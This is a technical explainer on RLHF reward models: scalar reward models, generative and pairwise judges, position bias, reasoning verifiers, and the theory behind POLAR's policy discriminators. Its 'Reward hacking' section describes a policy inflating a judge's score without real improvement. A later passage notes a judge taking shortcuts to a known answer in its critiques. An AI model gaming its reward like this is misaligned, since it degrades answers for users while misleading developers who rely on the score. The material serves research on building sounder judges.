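# Reward models that compare policy outputs: generative judges and pre-trained policy discriminators in RLHF

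## Reward models in RLHF and three ways to build a judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements of their answers. Many qualities people want in a chatbot, such as tact or a readable style, are hard to write down as rules, and no single correct answer demonstrates them. Picking the better of two answers is much easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then collect people's choices between pairs of model-written answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the best-known early system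 of this kind, followed these steps in 2022.

Some tasks need no learned scorer, because a short program can check a sum against the known answer or run code against tests. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that such checks are hard to design for open-ended work like writing and translation. For that work, training can only be as good as the model that scores the outputs. A "judge" here is any model whose output serves as the reward, whatever its design.

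### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A response is one complete output, which many papers call a "trajectory" or "rollout".

Each round of training starts with a batch of prompts from a dataset. The policy generates one or more responses to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then answers the next batch. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, such runs last for thousands or even millions of batches.

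Left to itself, this loop can carry the policy a long way from the sensible model it started as. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the judge's score, and π_init a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its size. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the responses the policy now produces, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the frozen copy. With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times likelier loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become rarer as training has shifted towards reasoning tasks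 with checkable answers, where many developers switch them off.

Three algorithms for the update step recur in work on judges. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which most early RLHF systems used, trains an additional network to predict the remaining reward at each token, and reinforces tokens that lead to more reward than predicted. It also clips the update, so it stops pushing a token's probability away from its earlier value once the probability has changed by a set fraction.

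*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which saves a lot of memory by removing that prediction network. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO rates each response by its score minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of numerical rewards. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model. In online DPO, as *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes it, the current policy or a recent version of it generates the pairs, and a judge labels them during training. The judge is normally a language model because human labels at every step would cost too much, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision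 Tasks* (2024) notes about the original version of the method.

PPO and GRPO need a numerical score for every response, whereas online DPO can train on just a choice between two responses, so a judge that suits one type of algorithm may be awkward to use with the other.

### The scalar reward model

The usual judge is a scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and one response as input and outputs a score. To build one, engineers start with a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single number.

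Nobody tells the model what the score should be. The training data consist of pairs, with a mark on the response that the annotator preferred, and the link between pairs and scores is a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice.

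Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, in which the question was who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, but added that political positions change and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores GPT-4's answer 2.0 and Flan-T5-XXL's 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. When the preferred answer scores 3 points higher, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05.

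Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same loss as 2 and 1. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and it can differ between prompts because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. A 2.0 for an answer about South Africa and a 2.0 for a sonnet need not mean equal quality. GRPO avoids this problem by subtracting the group's mean score, which removes any constant shared by all responses to a prompt.

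The scalar reward model therefore learns from comparisons but doesn't compare responses when it judges them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives the standard terms. A pointwise judge scores each response independently, while a pairwise judge receives two responses to the same prompt and returns the better one. Both terms describe how a judge evaluates responses, regardless of the data it was trained on.

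Critics of scalar reward models start with the price of labels. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) treats collecting preferences as the bottleneck of RLHF. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over some six weeks, as a smaller one, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Developers can get more comparisons for their money by having annotators rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. But those pairs overlap heavily, and a reward model overfits when they are scattered through its training data.

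People also disagree with one another. *TaP* (2025) had several annotators label the same 300 pairs and found nearly 80% agreement, above the 60–75% it cites for comparison. Clear instructions don't eliminate disagreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave a small group of PhD students an explicit written criterion for every comparison and still discarded 15% of its samples because the annotators reached no consensus. Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but probably not all. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) separated uncontroversial preferences from debatable ones, and its best labelling procedure matched verified human labels 93% of the time on the uncontroversial preferences and 84% on the debatable ones. The plain Bradley–Terry formula can't represent differences of taste because it assumes that all annotators share one underlying score. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring this variation can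 bias the reward model away from the population it is meant to represent.

The complaint most relevant to alternative designs is weak performance outside the training data. *PaTaRM* (2025) found that a scalar model from the Skywork series did very well on RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, but much worse on another, RM-Bench. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting. This explanation calls for some caution because *PaTaRM* proposes a competing design and two benchmarks can differ in difficulty as well as content. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about the tests themselves, that a reward model may do very well on clean examples but falter when users make typing errors or when the same answer appears in a different format or language.

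### Judges that write and judges that compare

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token and judges by producing text. Lambert reprints an influential prompt for this purpose from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It contains the user's question, two answers, and instructions to write a short explanation followed by a code for "A is better", "B is better" or a tie. It also instructs the model to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The training software must still convert the written verdict into a reward. *RightDiff* (2026) reserves the name "generative reward model" for models that developers have trained for judging, excluding general-purpose models that merely receive such a prompt. The wider sense, which covers both, is also common.

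Written verdicts let people read a judge's reasons, and, as *IRPM* (2026) notes, a judge that writes can put more computation into a judgement when it is used. Written verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, however. Lambert's textbook (September 2026 edition) still places generative reward models behind scalar ones on most tests of reward models. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the strongest scalar model had 8 billion parameters and picked the better response in 69.97% of pairs. Qwen3-235B, a far larger language model that ranked whole lists of responses in writing, scored 69.77%, and its rankings were much less consistent (16% on the benchmark's measure, against 58% for the scalar model).

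The policy discriminator is a newer design. Its best-known example is POLAR, which Dou and colleagues built at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University. POLAR takes a prompt, a candidate response from the policy, and a reference response that shows the desired behaviour. It returns a higher score the more the candidate looks like it came from the policy that produced the reference. It learned to do this in a pre-training stage, by learning to tell whether two responses came from the same language model.

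POLAR compares responses, but it doesn't belong with the generative judges because it produces no text. Like a scalar reward model, it ends in a linear layer that maps one internal state to one number. Its pre-training task and paired input are what make it new. The term "discriminative" adds to the confusion, because Zang and colleagues, like many others, use it for ordinary scalar reward models, where it has nothing to do with discriminating between policies.

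Whether a judge writes and whether it compares are separate questions, and all four combinations exist.

| | Reads one response alone | Reads a response beside another |
|---|---|---|
| **Returns a number through an added layer** | Scalar reward model | Policy discriminator (POLAR) |
| **Generates text** | Pointwise generative reward model | Pairwise generative reward model |

*IRPM* belongs in the lower left cell, the least familiar of the cells. It trains a judge that writes about a single response and grades it, using only pairwise preference data because grades for individual responses cost more to collect. *RRC* (2026) tried a similar judge that generates a quality label for one response, and used the probability of the favourable label as the reward. After the model had written out its reasoning, that probability tended to be close to 0 or 1, which made responses of similar quality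 hard to tell apart. *RRC* gives this as a reason to have generative judges compare responses instead.

The right-hand column also does not show how pairwise generative judges and POLAR differ in what they compare. A pairwise generative judge compares two candidates, either of which can win, while POLAR scores each candidate against a fixed reference. PPO can use these scores directly, and they can also rank candidates for the same prompt. However, a human writer or a strong language model has to supply a good reference response for every training prompt. This brings back part of the labelling cost that POLAR was meant to avoid, though one reference can serve for any number of candidates.

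### Reward hacking

Every judge in the table only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the judge's score. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises that score without the improvement it was meant to measure.

The South African example shows how it can start. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious than its rival, and the label does not record which of these qualities the annotator liked. Lambert lists a preference for long answers among the known biases of preference data. Suppose that, after training on thousands of such pairs, a reward model gives an extra half point to any answer that ends with advice to consult the latest sources. A policy in training will sooner or later produce such an ending by chance, receive the half point, and produce it more often. Eventually it adds the advice even to answers to simple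 arithmetic questions, which raises the average score but makes the answers worse.

Comparing responses does not by itself stop a judge from favoring longer ones, which is presumably why the MT-Bench prompt warns against judging by length. The KL penalty does not correct a faulty judge either. In the earlier calculation, it subtracts 0.23 points when a response becomes ten times more likely, so a half-point bonus from the judge still gives the policy a net gain.

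## How a language model produces a verdict that can serve as a reward

The training software usually turns a written verdict into a reward by using a single token, one of the words or word fragments that language models read and write.

### From the prompt to the reward

The judge's instructions can be much shorter than the MT-Bench prompt. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tells the judge to compare the responses for quality, relevance and clarity, and to return "A" if the first is better and "B" if the second is.

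*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A user asked for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One response read "Dolphin and shark." The other read "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." An untrained judge chose the longer answer because it was more detailed. A trained version of the same model chose the shorter one because the user had asked for two species and the longer answer named three.

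Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. If the software ignores everything except the logits of "A" and "B", the probability of a verdict for the first response is

$$P(\text{A} \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

where s is the whole input and z_A and z_B are the two logits. The right-hand side has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike a scalar reward model's scores, however, the judge's logits come from reading everything together, so they can change with the rival response, the wording of the instructions and the order of the two responses.

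The simplest reward is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, but this treats a verdict with a probability of 0.51 the same as one with a probability of 0.99. *GRAM* keeps the difference by using the probability itself as the reward. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) similarly uses a judge's confidence as the reward, to make training more robust to noise and ambiguity, but its judge checks a response against a reference answer.

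Mahan and colleagues propose a third reading, the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this equals the difference between the two responses' scores, so a PPO setup built for a scalar reward model can use it if one of the two responses is a fixed reference. But log-odds have no upper limit, so an overconfident judge can produce very large rewards. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 2.2, and 0.999 gives 6.9.

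### Position bias

Suppose the judge favours "Dolphin and shark" by 0.6 logits on its merits, but also adds 0.8 logits to whichever response comes first. This kind of position bias is common.

| Order | Logit difference | Probability that the short answer wins | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer first | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for the short answer | 0.80 | Short answer |
| Long answer first | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the long answer | 0.45 | Long answer |

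The judge picks the first response both times. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues run the judge in both orders and average the probabilities that the response y wins:

$$r(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{A} \mid y \text{ first}) + P(\text{B} \mid y \text{ second})\big)$$

The short answer gets (0.80 + 0.45)/2, or about 0.63, and the long one gets 0.37. Without position bias, the short answer's probability would have been 0.65, so averaging removes most of the error in this case.

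The alternative is to discard the pair when the two verdicts disagree. This suits online DPO, which can skip a pair, but it loses many close comparisons. Averaging is more natural for PPO and GRPO, which need scores. Both methods require running the judge twice.

Position bias can be severe without showing up in a judge's accuracy. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 response pairs for tasks with checkable answers. The model was right 54.7% of the time with the two responses in one order and 54.1% in the other. But it was right in both orders on only 30.2% of pairs, and its verdict changed with the order on 44.1%. Random guessing would give 25% and 50%. On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, swapping the order lowered the same model's accuracy from 67.4% to 42.3%.

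### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge can also write out its reasoning before the verdict token. The verdict's probability then depends on that reasoning as well as on the text before it.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, studied this on problems with definite answers. Their judge reads a single solution and answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether it is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the score. In the reasoning version, the judge first checks the solution step by step. Since a check can itself contain mistakes, the software samples several checks and averages:

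$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

Here v_i is the i-th written check and K is the number of checks, usually 32. Averaging also restores some intermediate scores, because a single piece of reasoning tends to push the verdict probability close to 0 or 1, as *RRC* found with its quality labels.

In one test problem, a man cancels a $60 cable package and replaces it with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of two other services, which cost $10 each before a 20% bundle discount. The solution being graded used $10 as the combined price of the two bundled services instead of the price of each, so it put the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and the savings at $42 instead of $34. A conventional verifier, which returned only a number, scored this solution 0.999. The reasoning judge found the error and scored it 0.0015.

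The benefit also appeared in best-of-N selection, where a judge picks one of many sampled solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% on its own and 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter reasoning judge chose among its solutions. Replacing a score with a yes/no token accounts for little of this gain, since the generative judge without written reasoning did about as well as the conventional verifier, or slightly better. Zhang and colleagues also found that judges improved when they were trained to imitate correct solutions as well as to check solutions, although too much imitation made them worse at checking.

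Maths is easier to judge because a judge can find an error by redoing a calculation, while it has no comparable way to determine whether a condolence letter is tactful.

### Training the judge

The simplest method is to prompt an existing model without further training. Mahan and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 response pairs for general instructions. The model agreed with the dataset's label 52.25% of the time when asked for an immediate verdict, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 67.75% when the model reasoned first and the verdict was decided by majority vote over 32 samples. Scalar reward models trained on the dataset reached 73–74%.

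Supervised fine-tuning closed that gap. The judge reads a labelled pair and learns to give the correct verdict token a higher probability. The training uses the same preference data as a scalar reward model, and the judge also scored 73–74% on UltraFeedback without writing any reasoning.

Training a judge to reason is harder because preference datasets rarely contain reasoning. In 2024, Mahan and colleagues adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) method, in which the judge writes reasoning and a verdict for each labelled pair and is then trained on the samples with the correct verdict. This gave an accuracy of 67.4%, about the same as prompting. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when they also used the failures, pairing reasoning that led to the correct verdict with reasoning that led to the wrong one and training the judge on these pairs with DPO. Imitating its own successes probably taught the judge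 little that it did not already do, whereas the pairs also taught it what to avoid.

An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning scored 62.85% on UltraFeedback, lower than before that training. Two further rounds of training on its own reasoning raised the score to 71.73%. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a judge learns poorly from text unlike what it would write itself. If so, that is a reason to train the judge on fresh samples of its own output.

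Whitehouse and colleagues train the judge in *J1* with reinforcement learning. They score its verdict like the answer to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 if it picks the better response and 0 otherwise. Throughout training, GRPO makes the reasoning and verdicts that earn a reward more likely. No human labelled the training pairs. For 5,000 maths prompts, the worse response was one with a wrong answer. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model distorted the user's instruction, and its answer to the distorted version served as the worse response to the original.

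This worked better than DPO on the same data. On the full PPE benchmark, which adds human preferences to the checkable tasks, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 59.8%, against 54.1% for EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with two rounds of DPO. At 70 billion parameters the margin was smaller, 69.6% against 67.9%. Subtracting points for wrong verdicts brought no consistent benefit.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to reduce position bias during training. They put both orders of every pair into the same batch, and in one version they rewarded the judge only if it was right in both. They also trained a pointwise judge, which scores each response separately from 0 to 10, so the order of the responses can't bias it. This judge was rewarded when it gave the better response the higher score. The table below shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness. The last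 column is the remainder after the other two.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with order, or scores tie | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, pairwise | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| *J1*, both orders in each batch | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% |
| *J1*, reward only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% |
| *J1*, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% |

The pointwise judge looks far better in the first column, but it is wrong in both orders much more often. If a coin toss settled every tie and every change of verdict, the three trained judges would be right 57.5%, 58.3% and 58.5% of the time. The consistency reward and the pointwise design made the judge more consistent but hardly more accurate. Consistency is not always an advantage, because software can detect a verdict that changes with the order and discard the pair, while a judge that is wrong in both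 orders passes its error on to the policy.

*IRPM* trains its pointwise judge in a related way, sampling four critiques, each with a score, for each response in a labelled pair. It rewards a score for the better response if it is above the worse response's average, and a score for the worse response if it is below the better response's average. *IRPM* also tested a reward that grew with the gap between the scores. With that reward, the judge kept widening the gap after it had ranked the two responses correctly, and training collapsed.

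*GRAM* instead begins with a training stage that uses no preference labels. The model reads a prompt and learns to write two different responses to it, one after the other. This stage needs only pairs of responses, which any language model can generate. The idea is that learning what responses to a prompt look like, and how they vary, makes it easier to learn which is better. Fine-tuning on labelled pairs then teaches the model to produce the verdict token, which it does without writing any reasoning.

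The fine-tuning stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. For a pair in which the first response is better, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(z_A - z_B) + \epsilon\,(z_A - z_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula and ε is the amount of smoothing. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and it always falls as the gap between the logits widens. The second term makes a wider gap cost something. At the setting of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues chose, the loss is lowest when the judge gives the preferred response a probability of 0.9, so extreme confidence no longer pays.

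Most of the improvement came from the added first stage. With an 8-billion-parameter model, plain fine-tuning on verdicts gave 80.0% on RewardBench, label smoothing alone 80.7%, and the full method 85.1%. Wang and colleagues simulated the unlabelled data by hiding the labels of 400,000 pairs from a preference dataset. These pairs probably resemble the later training data more than arbitrary text from language models would, and this resemblance matters. With 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries for fine-tuning, accuracy on summaries was 74.7% after a first stage on summaries, 67.4% after a first stage that excluded them, and 56.5% with no first stage.

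### DeepSeek-GRM and repeated sampling

The fixed instructions in these prompts specify the same qualities whatever the task, whereas DeepSeek-GRM writes its own criteria for each query. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces this judge, which is built from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The judge reads the prompt and the responses, states the principles for judging them, writes a critique that applies those principles, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. Its developers call it pointwise because each response gets its own score, but it reads the responses together, so a response's score can depend on the others.

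A judge that invents its own principles has to learn to write good ones. In a preliminary test on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% with only principles that had led to correct judgements. Gemma's score rose from 59.1% without principles to 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the selected ones.

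Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on sampled judgements. The developers removed judgements that reached the wrong result, along with queries that the model always judged correctly. For queries that it could not judge correctly, they revealed the best response and asked again, but the model sometimes took shortcuts to the known answer in its critiques. Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows. A judgement receives a reward of 1 if it gives the best response the highest score and −1 if it does not.

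DeepSeek-GRM is meant to run many times on the same query. In each run, the software shuffles the responses to counter position bias, and the model writes new principles before scoring them. The software then adds up each response's scores. Suppose three runs give "Dolphin and shark" scores of 7, 8 and 6, and give the longer answer 7, 6 and 6. Two of the three runs end in a tie, but "Dolphin and shark" wins by 21 to 19 in total. With eight runs, totals can range from 8 to 80, a much finer scale than the 1 to 10 of a single run.

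Some runs still produce bad critiques. To filter them out, the developers trained a "meta reward model", a scalar model that reads a judgement and estimates how likely it is to be correct. The software discards the half of the judgements with the lowest estimates and adds up the scores from the rest.

| DeepSeek-GRM, average over several benchmarks | All judgements | Filtered by the meta reward model |
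|---|---|---|
| 1 sampled judgement | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Going from 8 to 32 judgements takes four times the compute and adds less than a point. Filtering 8 judgements beats adding up all 32, so the best results for this generative judge depend on a scalar model. The total gain of 4.9 points is partly due to its baseline, a single judgement sampled with some randomness. A single judgement that always takes the likeliest token scores 69.9%, and 32 filtered judgements improve on that by 2.9 points. The principles add about as much, since a version without them scored 67.5% with one judgement.

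Liu and colleagues found that 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM roughly matched a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model on RewardBench. On PPE Correctness, though, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 63.2% with 32 filtered judgements, while a scalar reward model built from the same version of Gemma scored 66.7%.

Other judges benefit from repetition to different degrees. The 70-billion-parameter *J1* went from 69.6% to 70.4% on PPE with 32 samples. *IRPM*'s 32-billion-parameter judge gained more, from 77.2% to 79.6% with two samples and 81.4% with eight. Fewer ties are probably the main reason. A single sample from *IRPM* gave both responses the same score 8.2% of the time, and averaging eight samples reduced this to 0.47%. If the benchmarks count ties as errors, breaking that many ties at random would add almost four points, nearly the whole gain. Repetition may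 therefore help more by making the scores finer-grained than by correcting wrong judgments.

Token probabilities can also refine the scale. When Liu and colleagues took eight samples from a judge that relied on prompting alone, an unweighted vote added 0.6 points, and weighting the vote by token probabilities raised the gain to 1.1 points.

### Right verdicts with wrong critiques

A judge that chooses between two responses will be right half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict can follow poor reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues collected reasoning to train on, they kept only checks that ended in the correct yes or no, but many of those were still poor. They got better checks by giving the model a correct solution to compare against as it wrote them.

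The problem is more serious in reinforcement learning because GRPO gives every token in a sampled judgement the same credit. If a bad critique happens to end in the right verdict, the judge becomes more likely to write such a critique again. Open-ended maths problems are less vulnerable, since a faulty derivation rarely produces the correct number.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge reached the same verdict as a human critic for a different reason. Asked to compare two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge called both factually correct and chose the first for its better structure. The human critic preferred the first because the second contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness.

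To find out how common this is, the researchers used HelpSteer3, a preference dataset that includes human-written critiques, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the judges' critiques with the human ones. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human's, and a judge can notice a real fault that the human missed.

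Their remedy is to reward critiques that resemble human ones. A smaller language model, GPT-5-mini, extracts the main arguments from the judge's critique and the human's, then calculates an F1 score. This score combines the share of the judge's arguments that the human also made with the share of the human's arguments that the judge found. If the human made two points and the judge made three, including both of the human's, the shares are 2/3 and 1, and F1 is 0.8. If only one point matches, F1 is 0.4. A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if F1 exceeds 0.5, while a wrong verdict earns 0 regardless of the critique.

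Asking a language model directly whether a critique is sound is simpler, but less accurate, than having it compare the critique's main arguments with the human critique. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when it judged directly and 86% when it made the comparison. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%. The sample is small, but the differences are large.

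Few datasets contain human critiques, so Wang and colleagues train a scalar model, called MetaRM, on the available critiques and use it to predict the bonus for the rest of the data. MetaRM supplies rewards while the judge is being trained, whereas DeepSeek's meta reward model filters judgements when the judge is in use. MetaRM needs regular updates during training because its predictions get worse as the judge's writing changes. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed was worse than giving no bonus.

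The gain in accuracy is modest. Across seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% without the critique reward and 63.4% with it. (The paper reports the second average as 64.8%, but its seven individual scores average 63.4%.) The critique reward made each training step 26% longer. The critiques changed more visibly than the accuracy. Judges trained on verdicts alone relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while those trained with the critique reward more often used words like "incorrect" and "unrelated".

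*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) applies a stricter rule. The judge lists its reasons in order, and the software scores the list by how many human reasons it contains and how near the top they appear. The software then multiplies this score by the reward for the verdict. A correct verdict with none of the human reasons earns nothing, whereas under Wang and colleagues' rule it still earns 1.

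*IRPM* reports much better critiques from a judge that was never trained on human critiques. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet reviewed 1,000 of the judge's critiques and found 96% factually correct and 86% causally relevant to the score. GPT-5 also inferred the scores from the critiques alone, and its inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual scores. But this kind of direct review by a language model did poorly on the 49 hand-labelled critiques. And a high correlation shows only that the score follows from the critique, which can be true even when the critique is flawed. In the French Revolution example, the verdict followed from a critique that praised the first answer's structure and missed the second answer's errors.

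## Why telling two policies apart can yield a reward

Generative judges learn from pairs in which one response is known to be better. POLAR's pre-training uses no such labels and instead teaches the judge to recognise whether two responses came from the same policy. The KL-penalised objective of ordinary RLHF connects this task to response quality, although the two seem largely unrelated.

### The reward implied by two policies

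For a given reward r and penalty coefficient β, the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results to add up to 1. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists used it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

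*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy π, the objective on a prompt x equals

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term is the same for every policy, so raising the penalised reward is equivalent to reducing the divergence from π\*. Every reward function therefore implies a target policy.

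Dou and colleagues run the formula backwards, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) did before them. Taking logarithms gives the reward that would lead from the initial policy to a chosen target:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β is 0.1.

| Response | Initial probability | Target probability | Ratio | Reward |
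|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.092 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +0.092 |

The constant is zero here. Adding 7 to all three rewards would change Z(x) but not the best policy, because normalizing the probabilities cancels the extra factor.

The starting policy has an average reward of −0.027 and no KL penalty. The target policy has an average reward of +0.027 and a penalty of 0.027, for a net result of 0, the best possible. A policy that always gives the third response has the highest average reward, 0.092, but its penalty of 0.161 brings the net result to −0.069. Without the penalty, that policy would score highest, and training would overshoot the target. The reward therefore leads to the target only if training keeps the KL penalty, at the same β that set the size of the rewards.

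### Getting the ratio from a classifier

Calculating these rewards directly requires the probability of each response under both policies. Those probabilities are unavailable for a human writer or a commercial model that returns only text. A classifier can instead estimate the ratio of the two probabilities from samples.

Suppose a classifier is trained on an equal mix of responses from the initial and target policies to tell which policy each came from. For the third response, the ideal classifier would give the target a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. The log-odds are ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92, and multiplying by β gives the reward in the table, 0.092. By Bayes' rule, β times the log-odds equals the reward for every response.

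If there are more samples from one policy than from the other, the log-odds shift by a constant, as *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) shows. Having twice as many samples from the initial policy as from the other would lower every response's log-odds by ln 2, which again leaves the best policy unchanged.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses a discriminator's log-odds as the policy's reward, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Such a discriminator works for only one target, but POLAR's judge also takes a reference response as input, so the target can change with every prompt.

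### What POLAR's pre-training loss learns

Each pre-training example contains three responses to one prompt. One policy writes the reference t and a candidate y⁺, and a different policy writes the other candidate, y⁻. Leaving out the prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+, t) - r(y^-, t)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the response from the same policy as the reference taking the place of the response the annotator preferred.

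Machine-learning researchers have studied such contrastive losses for years. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that the best possible score recovers the ratio between the distributions of the right and wrong candidates, up to a constant factor. Applied to POLAR, and after taking logarithms, this gives

$$r^*(y, t) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{same author as } t)}{P(y \mid \text{different author from } t)} + C$$

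One wrong candidate per example is enough for training. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) found that the optimum does not depend on the number of wrong candidates, and *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) proved that, under its assumptions, training with one converges on the right answer as the data grow.

In a simple example, two equally common policies can answer only a or b. Policy 1 answers a 80% of the time, and policy 2 answers a 20% of the time. If the reference is a, there is an 80% chance that it came from policy 1. A second response from the same policy is then a with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A response from the other policy is a with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. With C set to zero, candidate a scores ln(0.68/0.32), about +0.75, and candidate b scores about −0.75.

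The reward's zero point is arbitrary, as it is with a scalar reward model, and here it can vary with the reference as well as the prompt.

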